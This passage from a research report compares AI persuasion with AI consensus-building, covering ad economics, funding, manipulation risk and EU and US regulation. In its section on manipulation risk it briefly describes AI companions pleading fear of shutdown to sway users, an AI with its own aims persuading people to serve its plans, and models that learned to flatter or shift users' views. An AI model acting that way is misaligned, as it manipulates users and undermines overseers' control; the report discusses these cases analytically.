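| Skill against humans | 2026: AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in text chats | 2024: people preferred AI's statements to those of trained amateurs |
| People reached | ChatGPT, which carries ads, has 1.2 billion users a week | Over 200 million Americans saw a note on Meta's apps in July 2026; the Habermas Machine study had 5,734 participants |
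| Effect on real decisions | Median Facebook campaign: one extra purchase or similar action per 5,000 viewers | Notes on X: 11.6% fewer reposts over a post's life; no comparable evidence that AI mediation changed public policy |

AI showed skill at consensus-building earlier, with promising results even before the Habermas Machine. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested ways for one person in a divisive online conversation to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, although neither changed their policy positions.

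But the persuasion result is much stronger, because the AI beat experts. AI had already outperformed ordinary people in the covert experiment on Reddit. The Habermas Machine only modestly outperformed amateurs, and the charity studies did not compare AI with human facilitators. The dates therefore show that AI consensus-building did not depend on AI persuasion coming first, but they do not show that it is more advanced.

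Consensus-building clearly reaches fewer people than advertising. In 2013, Lewis and Rao could already study online ad campaigns that reached millions of people, while Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021. The gap is also larger than the audience for notes suggests, because someone who reads a note sees the result of an agreement between other people without taking part in one. Meta's 1.4 million contributors have produced only about 50,000 notes in a year and a half, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

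Advertising and ranking are far ahead of AI mediation. They work on people who have opened an app for some other reason, whereas a mediator needs people who are willing to talk with their opponents. The gap between conversational AI persuasion and AI mediation is smaller, because both mostly take place in experiments and few voters reply to campaign chatbots.

The third comparison is the least certain. Fewer reposts and extra purchases are different outcomes, so we cannot tell from the percentages which technology has more influence. The evidence for ads is far better, and comes from hundreds of large randomised experiments. In the charity studies, the AI facilitators' clearest effect on a real decision was to move money away from one of the charities. Showing that mediation improves public decisions would take a different kind of experiment, such as one that randomly gives some town councils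 an AI mediator and tracks their decisions.

### Why agreement is harder to score than a click

A click comes from one person, takes a second, and leaves a record that software can learn from immediately. A single result from the Habermas Machine takes five people a quarter of an hour. Meta trained AdLlama's reward model on about 7 million pairs of ads. To collect 7 million group results, a company would need 8.75 million hours of people's time, which would cost about $131 million at the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid. (A real project could manage with fewer, since each discussion produces several rankings.)

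DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine on data from about 2,100 people. That small amount of specialised data was enough for it to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given only written instructions.

Predictions can fill in some missing votes. In Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues' *Agora* (2026), a tool for practising consensus-finding, a language model used interviews with 90 people to predict their stances on two policies with 82% accuracy. But the interviews had covered those policies, so the model would probably do worse on a compromise that nobody had discussed.

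The outcome that matters may also come much later. The United States needed 20 years of public consultation to replace its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. A week-long A/B test can measure whether people like a draft, but not whether they will still support it once they have had to give something up for it.

Agreement can also be mistaken or insincere. In Shao's data, 24 of the 100 human groups reached full agreement by the strictest count, and 13 of those 24 agreed on a wrong answer. In the charity studies, groups had more say over the donations if they agreed, which gave members a reason to give way whatever they believed. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that making consensus the goal may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own conclusions.

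Groups can also agree because AI dominates the conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another in pairs over 40 rounds, until the group settled on a common description. When one member in eight was an AI, the group agreed more than an all-human group did. Agreement fell when a third or half were AIs, and recovered when three-quarters were. People in the groups with one AI in eight settled on everyday comparisons such as a sitting rabbit, while people in the groups that were three-quarters AI adopted the AIs' lists of triangles and squares. Both kinds of group would score about the same on a measure of agreement alone.

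People can agree on a statement because it says very little. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement on Habermolt and had two language models judge the results. The statements that best represented the agents' views scored 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A model told to be specific wrote statements that scored 2.9 to 3.9, but they represented the agents less well. A company that trained a mediator on approval alone would probably get vaguer statements.

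## Why has more money gone into persuasion than into consensus-building?

Companies will spend about $1.34 trillion on advertising in 2026. Known grants for AI that helps people agree total a few million dollars, or roughly $100 million if we include loosely related programmes. One reason for the gap is that an advertiser keeps the profit from extra sales, while an agreement benefits a whole group, so no single member will pay its full cost. But most ad spending pays for media space rather than research, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

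### What advertisers pay for

The $1.34 trillion is a forecast by the research company WARC Media, up 11.9% from 2025. Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026) gives WARC's breakdown, which includes $394.6 billion for social media, $295.7 billion for search and $202.1 billion for retail media (ads on shopping sites such as Amazon). Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta are expected to take 59.7% of all ad spending outside China.

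Other forecasts for 2026 range from $1.06 trillion to $1.42 trillion. The lower figure is from Dentsu's *Ad Spend Growth Is Projected to Slow to 5.0% in 2026* (2026), and the higher is from the consultancy Madison & Wall, reported in EMARKETER's *Global ad spending ticks up as AI drives growth* (2026). The range is wide partly because forecasters define advertising differently. Several have raised their growth forecasts during the year. WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, raised its forecast from 8.9% in June to 11% by December, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid 'radical uncertainty' in global ad market* (2026).

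A shoe shop that spends $1,000 on Instagram ads pays Meta to show them and does no research into persuasion. WARC's total also includes $176.2 billion for television (Rijo, 2026, *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*). Companies spent heavily on ads long before machine learning chose who saw them. Ad revenue has only now passed the share of GDP it reached at the dot-com peak of 2000 (WPP Media, 2026, *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast*). Much of the money platforms now collect would once have gone to newspapers and broadcasters.

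The platforms do the research, and ads pay for most of it at Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, ads brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Capital spending was $34.91 billion that quarter, and Meta expects $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year. Quarterly capital spending was $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), so it has grown by 80%.

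Capital spending doesn't measure persuasion research either. It leaves out most salaries and includes computing for every kind of AI that Meta builds, such as its general-purpose model Muse Wonder. The totals don't show how much of that computing is used to rank ads and posts.

### What funders pay for agreement

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied and that far more than ten were qualified, so the budget limited the number of projects more than a shortage of qualified applicants did. One winning team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants that had over 72% support from each of three groups, Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information.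 OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models, but did not state the team's budget.

Later grants have been of similar size or smaller. The Packard Foundation gave $250,000 in 2026 for an AI tool that helps policymakers understand public opinion, as part of a project on citizens' assemblies (Packard Foundation, *The Change Org Charitable Foundation*, 2026). Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) announced $1 million for ten projects on AI and democracy. Consensus-building among polarised citizens is one of many aims those projects can choose, along with fact-checking and government transparency. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invites proposals for AI tools that improve collective deliberation, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000.

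The larger programmes are less closely related:

- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026 it announced that it was closing the fund responsible and would support fewer projects than planned, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.
- Humanity AI, a fund shared by several philanthropies, announced more than $18 million in grants for AI that serves the public in general (Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026)).
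- The British government's research agency ARIA is spending £49.8 million on Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents deal with one another securely. This concerns coordination between agents, not consensus among people who disagree.

The OpenAI, Packard and Mozilla grants total $2.25 million, which Meta earns from ads in about five minutes. With the three larger programmes, the total is roughly $100 million, or three and a half hours of Meta's ad revenue. More than half of this funding is ARIA's.

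This count is very incomplete. It leaves out European Union research projects such as ORBIS, which is developing AI-enhanced tools for deliberation, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS. It also leaves out what Google DeepMind spent on the Habermas Machine, what X and Meta spend on Community Notes, and what governments spend on running citizens' assemblies. Volunteers write and rate Community Notes, so much of the work doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

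The true total could therefore be many times higher. But if just 0.1% of ad spending went towards making ads work better, that would be $1.34 billion a year, about 13 times the generous count. Persuasion very probably receives more research money too, though the ratio is much smaller than total ad spending would suggest.

### Who benefits and who pays

An advertiser can see the sales attributed to its ads within days, and it keeps the profit on them. The experiments on ads showed that the reports often include purchases people would have made anyway. This overcounting can increase spending, because an advertiser sets its budget by what it believes its ads achieved.

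Platforms have a more reliable reason to invest in persuasion than in consensus-building. If a better ranking model raised Meta's ad revenue by 1%, Meta would gain about $630 million a quarter and keep all of it. Meta could also detect an improvement in conversions within weeks by running an A/B test.

Helping people agree rarely makes anyone money in this way. Suppose 1,000 residents disagree about whether to close a street to cars. An AI mediator that costs $10,000 could help them settle the dispute, which would be worth $50 to each of them. The total benefit would be $50,000, five times the cost, but no resident would pay $10,000 for a $50 benefit.

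The residents could each pay $10 and end up $40 better off. But a resident who keeps her $10 gets the settlement anyway if enough others pay, and if too few others pay, her $10 won't be enough to buy it. Many residents may therefore wait for others to pay. Economists call the settlement a public good, because one person's benefit does not reduce another's and the people who paid cannot exclude those who didn't.

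Now suppose that the owner of a car park on the street would lose $15,000 from the closure. He would spend $10,000 on ads against it if he expected them to prevent it. Nobody may pay to secure the residents' $50,000 benefit, even though the owner will fund a persuasion campaign to protect his $15,000. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

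The mediator might still find a buyer. The town council could pay from taxes, or the residents could each pledge $10, to be collected only if the pledges reach $10,000. Someone would have to organise either payment, whereas the car park owner can act alone.

### Two shops and a $100 million market

Competition can also push companies to spend more on ads than is good for them as a group. Economists often study this with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each rival's share of a prize equals its share of the spending. Suppose two equally good shoe companies compete for a market worth $100 million before advertising costs. If company A spends *a* million dollars on ads and company B spends *b*, then:

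A's profit = 100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

Without ads, two firms, A and B, would split the market and earn $50 million each. If they agreed to spend only $5 million each on ads, both would earn $45 million. But if A secretly raised its spending to $17 million, it would take 77% of the market and earn about $60 million, and B would have to respond.

Once both companies spend $25 million, neither can gain by changing its budget. A's profit would fall from $25 million to $24.4 million if it cut its budget to $20 million, and to $24.5 million if it raised its budget to $30 million. The companies still split the market evenly, but together they have spent $50 million.

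The model also helps explain the demand for better advertising technology. Suppose an AI tool makes each dollar of ads 10% more effective and costs $2 million. After both companies adjust their ad budgets, company A earns:

| | B does not buy the tool | B buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy the tool** | $25.0 million | $22.7 million |
| **A buys the tool** | $25.4 million | $23.0 million |

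A and B each do better by buying the tool, whatever the other does. So both buy it, still split the market evenly, and each earn $2 million less than if the tool did not exist. The company that makes the tool collects $4 million and can spend that money on developing a better version. Companies could therefore keep paying for better persuasion technology even if ads never increased the total number of shoes sold.

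A mediation tool doesn't create this pressure. If one town uses it to settle a dispute, the next town loses nothing by waiting.

### What the contest leaves out

In the contest model, ads only move customers between companies. The economist Alfred Marshall called such advertising combative and contrasted it with constructive advertising, which tells people about things they may want. Kyle Bagwell's survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2007) distinguishes three views of what ads do. They may change people's tastes, inform them, or make a product more enjoyable for those who already like it, as when an ad gives a watch prestige.

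Bagwell's survey covers evidence for each view. A well-known 1972 study by the economist Lee Benham supports the informative view. It found that glasses cost more in American states that banned ads for them, probably because customers found it harder to compare prices. eBay's search ads also fit this view, since they worked mainly on people who did not know the site well. If the shoe companies' ads brought in enough people who had not known about the shoes, both companies could earn more than they would without ads.

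Much of the $50 million goes to platforms, which use some of it to provide free search, video and messaging. WPP Media expects advertising to be the main way to make AI services affordable to large numbers of people, and ChatGPT's free version already carries ads. The cost to society as a whole is less than $50 million and consists of the labour and computing that go into the ads, and viewers' time.

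Whether this is a good bargain depends on the ad and the service. Ads that mainly move customers between brands may still fund a map app that people value highly, or a service that many of its own users would prefer not to exist, as the study of students and TikTok found.

### Agreement that companies will buy

Some AI for reaching agreement already has paying customers. Walmart, for example, has used Pactum's negotiating software to agree terms with suppliers. Online marketplaces run systems for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, and ride-hailing apps match drivers with passengers. An ad auction is also partly a matching system, because it can help someone who wants running shoes find a shop that sells them.

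These services can charge because the people who benefit are few and easy to identify. Suppose two companies have a dispute that would cost each $40,000 in legal fees, and a mediator can settle it for $10,000. If they split the fee, each pays $5,000 and saves $35,000. Neither can leave the bill to the other, because the mediator can refuse to start until both have paid. If the dispute involved 1,000 residents, a mediator who waited for everyone to pay might never start.

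ARIA's programme thesis for Scaling Trust describes AI as "collapsing" Coasean transaction costs, meaning the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. If that is right, companies will pay for a lot of AI that helps people cooperate. But most of it may help people make deals that both sides want, which is easier than helping opponents agree on immigration or taxes.

It also matters who the customer is. Software that negotiates for Walmart aims to get good terms from the supplier, so it is closer to a persuader than to a mediator with equal duties to both sides. A public mediator needs both sides to trust it, which can rule out some sources of money. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, relies entirely on donations and does not accept commercial funding. It presents its donors' support as a way to stay independent,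 so its lack of commercial income is partly a choice and does not show that nobody would pay.

Companies also fund bridging when it solves a problem for them. Misleading posts can damage X's and Meta's reputations, and Community Notes may cost them less than professional fact-checkers.

### Does demand decide what gets built?

Ad money paid for three things that a system for influencing behaviour needs: software that ranks posts and ads, records of how billions of people respond, and the computing to learn from those records. Most of this is hard to reuse for mediation, because a record of clicks does not show which compromise two opponents would accept.

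Coefficient Giving expects a similar pattern in AI generally, with companies improving their models mainly on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly worth money. It therefore expects them to fix obvious factual errors, but thinks they may leave subtle biases that do not hurt sales. The funder wanted to pay for work that companies would neglect, such as fact-checkers and tools for analysing arguments. It decided to close the fund within weeks of the application deadline, which shows how heavily work without commercial customers can depend on one donor.

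The cost of data alone does not explain why companies have not built large mediation systems. Collecting 7 million group results would cost an estimated $131 million, which Meta earns from ads in under five hours. If a mediator trained on this data raised Meta's revenue by even 1%, the company could recover the cost in a few weeks. Companies seem to lack a way to earn money from the results, though more funding would not shorten the years it can take to learn whether an agreement lasts.

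Commercial demand appears to have more influence over which systems companies release and keep improving than over which ones researchers can build. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a consensus-building system, without an obvious paying customer. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, one of the world's largest sellers of ads, so ad revenue can help pay for consensus-building research. But Alphabet has not put the machine into a product on the scale of Search or YouTube.

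### General models help both

The link between ad money and persuasion is weaker for language models. The AIs that beat champion debaters included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads, and OpenAI had only just begun to sell ads when it released GPT-5.4. Companies built these models for many uses, including writing code and answering questions, and their ability to persuade was a by-product.

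The models used for persuasion can also support consensus-building. A model that can explain one side's argument clearly can be used to win people over or to write a statement that represents them fairly. X, for example, built its AI note writer on Grok, a general-purpose model. Meta now spends some of its ad revenue on general models, so advertising may fund better mediators as well as better persuaders. Foresight Institute warns that systems that make cooperation easier can also make manipulation easier.

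General progress in AI may help persuasion more than consensus-building, because a general model may need more work to become a good mediator than a good persuader. Written instructions were enough to make commercial models strong persuaders. But Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions mediated worse than the specially trained Habermas Machine, and the charity facilitators, which also had only instructions, did not significantly raise agreement.

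If this difference persists, persuasion will improve whenever companies release a better general model, while mediation will also need someone to pay for specialised data. But the comparison is unfair, because the persuasion tests used leading models from 2026, while Gemini 1.5 Pro is from 2024 and the charity facilitators were small models. A leading 2026 model might mediate just as well with instructions alone.

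## Does this order of arrival raise the risk of manipulation?

This order of arrival raises the risk somewhat. A few companies can already reach billions of people, record what they do and test messages on them, and whoever controls those systems could use them for other purposes. But learning to predict clicks does not teach software how to change a political belief. A chatbot trained on how its users' opinions respond to what it says would be more dangerous, and current law restricts this only in limited cases.

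### Two warnings from before ChatGPT

Kokotajlo began with tools that existed in a weak form in 2020, such as feeds that choose what people read and software that tests messages. He expected them to improve along with data and AI. Persuasion doesn't require a machine that matches people at everything, so strong tools could arrive before such a machine does. They would also learn from millions of conversations at once, which no earlier propagandist could do. Groups with more money and data would get the best tools and use them to win converts and keep their own members loyal. He thought this would probably leave fewer, stronger ideologies and a society worse at noticing and solving its problems.

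In 2021, Barnes put more weight on how much time people spend with whoever is persuading them. Short encounters with strangers rarely change minds, and evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but no campaign can give every voter a charismatic friend. AI companions and assistants could change that. They are also easy to train, because developers can ask people what they think right after a conversation. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour.

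Barnes gave a 30% chance that a very trusted assistant would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. People would rely on it more than on their friends for questions they couldn't check themselves. Barnes gave a 15% chance to a much stronger kind of persuasion, in which half of the people who talked to an AI would come to trust it above other sources, even after a warning that it might lie.

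| Premise | Whose | Borne out by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong persuasion can come before AI that matches people at everything | Both | Yes, in text chats with willing strangers, where AI beat champion debaters |
| Quick feedback makes persuasion easy to train | Both | Yes for ad clicks; for opinions too, but with small gains for the best models |
| Training on users' ratings produces AI that tells people what they want to hear | Barnes | Yes, judging by OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update |
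| People will use assistants and companions enough for these to shape their opinions | Barnes | Partly: over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, but its long-run effect on their opinions is unknown |
| Persuasion tools may improve faster than defences | Kokotajlo | Unclear: people rarely notice false claims, but a short warning weakens the effect |
| Ideologies will become stronger and more isolated from one another | Both | No good evidence so far |

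Kokotajlo worried that persuasion would improve faster than defences against it, and Barnes asked whether it would arrive before AI that can make plans over months. Neither compared it with consensus-building. A mediator that helps neighbours agree about a street does not protect them from a misleading ad. Community Notes is an exception, because each note reflects agreement between opponents and also warns readers. The risk of manipulation therefore depends more on persuasion's lead over fact-checking, law and public awareness than on its lead over mediation.

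### Who could use these systems, and for what

Large platforms and assistants have an audience, records of its behaviour, the means to run tests, and some trust. Someone who wants to manipulate people could use all of these, but few outsiders would get them all.

The platform itself has the best access. In March 2024, when the US Congress was considering a bill to force the sale of TikTok, the app prompted American users to phone their representatives, and a flood of calls followed within hours. The House still passed the bill within a week, by 352 votes to 65, and the calls may have strengthened the case against TikTok.

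Users would find a change in ranking much harder to notice than a prompt. In one experiment, switching on X's ranked feed made people's policy views more conservative, although the experiment does not show that X intended this. Barnes imagined a more personal version, in which a company threatened with regulation has its AI companions tell users that they are afraid of being shut down.

An advertiser gets the audience and the benefit of the platform's predictions, but usually not the data behind them. Suppose a clinic sells a useless cure and pays the platform for each sale. The ad system learns that desperate patients buy it and shows them more of the clinic's ads, even if nobody at the clinic or the platform chose to target desperate people. The clinic still has to outbid other advertisers and get past the platform's rules. OpenAI, for example, keeps ads away from conversations about health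 and politics.

A political campaign is mostly another paying client, but a government can also give orders. Barnes mentions two Chinese chatbots, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, which went offline in 2017 and returned with changes to stop them criticising the Communist Party. A government that controls what a popular assistant leaves out doesn't need to argue well to influence its users. It could also automate work that people do now. Barnes cites an estimate that party workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts, or 0.5% of the total.

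An AI system with aims of its own might persuade people to carry out its plans without them knowing the plans were its own. It would not need an ad system to do this, because an assistant already talks to its users, knows a lot about them and has their trust. Barnes argued that once AI can out-plan people, persuasion is only one of several ways it could gain power. The simulated recommender that learned to change its users' tastes is weak evidence that an AI would manipulate people for its own aims, since it was only pursuing the engagement its designers rewarded. The GPT-4o update shows only that a model can pass its company's tests and still influence people badly after release.

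### Does skill at selling carry over to politics?

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that capabilities built for advertising transfer to manipulation. A platform can show its audience a political message as easily as a shoe ad, but a model that predicts clicks can predict persuasion only to the extent that clicks correlate with changes of mind.

Take a campaign that has made ten ads and wants to run the best one. Using the earlier estimates for American campaigns, suppose the average ad wins 1.5 votes per 10,000 viewers, with a standard deviation of 0.75 between ads. If the campaign picks the ad with the highest score on some test, it can expect:

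votes per 10,000 viewers = 1.5 + ρ × 0.75 × 1.54

Here ρ is the correlation between the test score and the ads' true effects, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten usually lies above the average. A perfect test of persuasion would give about 2.7 votes. If the campaign chose the ad by predicted clicks that had a correlation of only 0.1 with votes won, it would get 1.6 votes, barely more than by picking at random. The real correlation is uncertain, but the voter registration ads drew plenty of engagement and no detectable registrations, which suggests it can be very low.

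The training method carries over much better than the model does. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on changes in opinion instead of clicks. At Barnes's rate, matching its 56,283 training conversations with ten-minute chats would cost about $190,000, so a large company or a government could easily afford far more. But it might not gain much, since the method did little to make commercial models more persuasive.

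Feed companies also find it harder than chatbot companies to learn what people believe, because a feed mostly records what people do, while chatbot users often write down their opinions and reasons. Kokotajlo noted in 2020 that language models were making it cheap to measure things like ideology. The owner of an assistant could have another model read a user's later chats and estimate whether the user had adopted some view, then train the assistant on those estimates. There is no public evidence that any company does this, but it would require no new technology or surveys, and it could produce a system that is good at changing beliefs without anyone designing its arguments.

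### Would people and rivals push back?

Rival persuaders may cancel each other out. This seems likely for many brands and possible in elections where both parties have good tools. Kokotajlo considered a more hopeful possibility, that the truth would win if every side had strong arguments, but thought it improbable after two decades of widespread internet use. Cancelling out also requires both sides to reach the same people. A candidate can answer a rival's television ad, but not a private conversation she never sees. If the platform itself favours one side, the other side can't simply buy equal treatment.

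Audiences may also become more suspicious. A one-line warning about political bias reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%, although book buyers who had seen a warning and labels still mostly chose what the chatbot was promoting. Suspicion can also do harm, since a voter who ignores every message about polling places because some are fake will miss the real one.

The measured effects of ads are a stronger reason for calm. At 1.5 votes per 10,000 viewers, an ad that reached five million voters would win 750 votes, enough to decide only a very close election. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection, arguing that small advantages in spreading an idea can matter a great deal. If everyone who takes up an idea passes it on to one other person, the number of new believers in each round stays constant. If a better message raises this to 1.1 people, the twentieth round brings in about 6.1 times as many as the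 first (1.1¹⁹ ≈ 6.1). But there is no sign of such growth in the experiments. Most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded when researchers asked again five to ten months later, and few people who change their mind about a policy recruit others.

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

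The result is encouraging, particularly because people who believe conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence. But it depended on researchers choosing the right target and the model sticking to facts. Barnes warned that automated correction can turn into persuasion towards whatever the authorities currently believe, and gave the example of platforms removing posts that suggested COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People also have to agree to the conversation, and someone who is sure of a theory may see no reason to.

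### Power without large effects

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that looking for individual victims misses most of what is wrong with "automated influence", their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to shape their behaviour. They accept that online ads have little effect on most individuals. They worry about "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt will probably fail but many attempts can move a whole group. The few people who run the system then have power over a population, even though no single member has much to complain about.

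Asking individuals for consent doesn't solve this problem. Benn and Lazar point out that a company may need data from only 20% of a population to train a good predictive model. If that many people agree to share their data, the company can infer much the same things about everyone else from details they can't avoid revealing, such as what device they use. Someone who refuses tracking therefore gains very little, and their only real alternative is to stay offline.

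They also argue that uncertainty about manipulation can do harm even when nobody is being manipulated. If people suspected that something in the water was turning some citizens into robots under someone else's control, and the only company able to test the water kept the results secret, they would stop taking one another's opinions seriously, even if the water was clean.

The small effects found in experiments weaken part of this case. Benn and Lazar wrote before the results of the 2020 election experiments appeared, and they assumed that automated influence had surely played a significant role in recent political upheaval. The experiments give little support for that. If a company can move only a few votes, it has little power over elections, however few people run it. The point about secrecy holds up better, because researchers could measure those effects only with Meta's cooperation. Benn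 and Lazar see no easy remedy, because any rules need an enforcer and they do not want to give governments the power that platforms have now.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems, including chatbots and feeds, that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a different $7 book would almost certainly be legal, and so might one that moves a million voters very slightly, because significant harm would be hard to prove.

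The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms and bars platforms from targeting ads with profiles of minors or with sensitive data such as people's religion or political opinions. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission is now applying this duty to addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. It reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

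In November the European Commission turned to what TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. TikTok called this finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reported that TikTok had called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum could be about $11 billion.

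The Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", but Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable. The scientific evidence is also open to dispute, because the experiments on overuse did not isolate how much of it ranking causes. A feed that met all these demands could still favour one side in politics.

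A separate EU regulation has applied to political advertising since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label that identifies the sponsor. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. When researchers removed targeted political ads from Facebook feeds in 2020, they found no significant effect. The regulation restricts such ads but does not govern how feeds rank unpaid political posts, even though this kind of ranking shifted opinions on X.

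### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces, and the limits on ads that use sensitive data or profiles of minors, from platforms to every business that deals with consumers online. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves this out. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force.

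The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this clarification. A company that runs a feed could then break consumer law by keeping people scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

The main requirement for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. An off switch might still help more than critics expect.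 In the phone experiment, most people who could set time limits did so, and average use fell, though they had volunteered for the study.

The proposed Act would probably not help the man who sees "Only two left in your size". The message is true, and a weakness for scarce goods would not meet the Act's test for vulnerability, which includes personal circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair judgement. Political persuasion is also largely outside the Act's scope, because the Act covers businesses' commercial practices towards consumers.

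### American verdicts

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from courts. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who say social media harmed them have sued over the apps' design instead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children.

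These cases can make addictive design expensive, especially if thousands of similar claims succeed. But the New Mexico penalty equals only about 13 hours of Meta's current ad revenue. The Los Angeles approach also requires a plaintiff who can show that an app injured her. An adult whose feed nudged her towards a different vote would find it very hard to prove that it changed her mind, let alone that the change was an injury.

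## What does this order do to collective decisions, and can it be changed?

Influence on individuals can make group decisions worse by giving many people the same error, letting the side with better persuasion tools beat the side with the better case, or lowering the trust that agreements depend on. The mathematics of shared errors is clear, but there is little evidence that AI persuasion has damaged real collective decisions in any of these ways. Several proposals would speed up the development of tools that help people reason and agree. Researchers have tested one approach, changing how feeds rank posts, in a large field experiment and found small effects.

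### When many people make the same mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which is about majority votes between two options, one of which is right. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, adding voters makes the majority more reliable.

Suppose 101 residents vote on which of two flood barriers would protect their town better, and each has a chance *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

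P(majority right) = sum over *k* from 51 to 101 of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*)

C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. If *p* is 55%, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the maker of the worse barrier then runs a campaign that lowers every resident's chance of being right to 49%, the majority is right only about 42% of the time. A six-point drop in each resident's accuracy therefore halves the majority's accuracy. The same drop has a larger effect in larger groups. With 10,001 voters, the majority goes from almost certainly right to right about 2% of the time.

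The damage depends on how one-sided the persuasion is, because an equal campaign in the other direction cancels it. If the maker of the better barrier raises everyone by six points, each resident's chance of being right returns to 55% and the majority's to 84%. Even if the two campaigns reach different halves of the residents, leaving one half at 49% and the other at 61%, the majority is still right about 84% of the time.

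Six points is also far more than experiments on political ads have found. The average campaign ad shifts 1.5 votes per 10,000 viewers, which would lower the majority's reliability in this example by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Chatbots have a much larger effect per conversation, but in one 2026 campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if the chatbot persuaded all of them to choose the wrong answer, average accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

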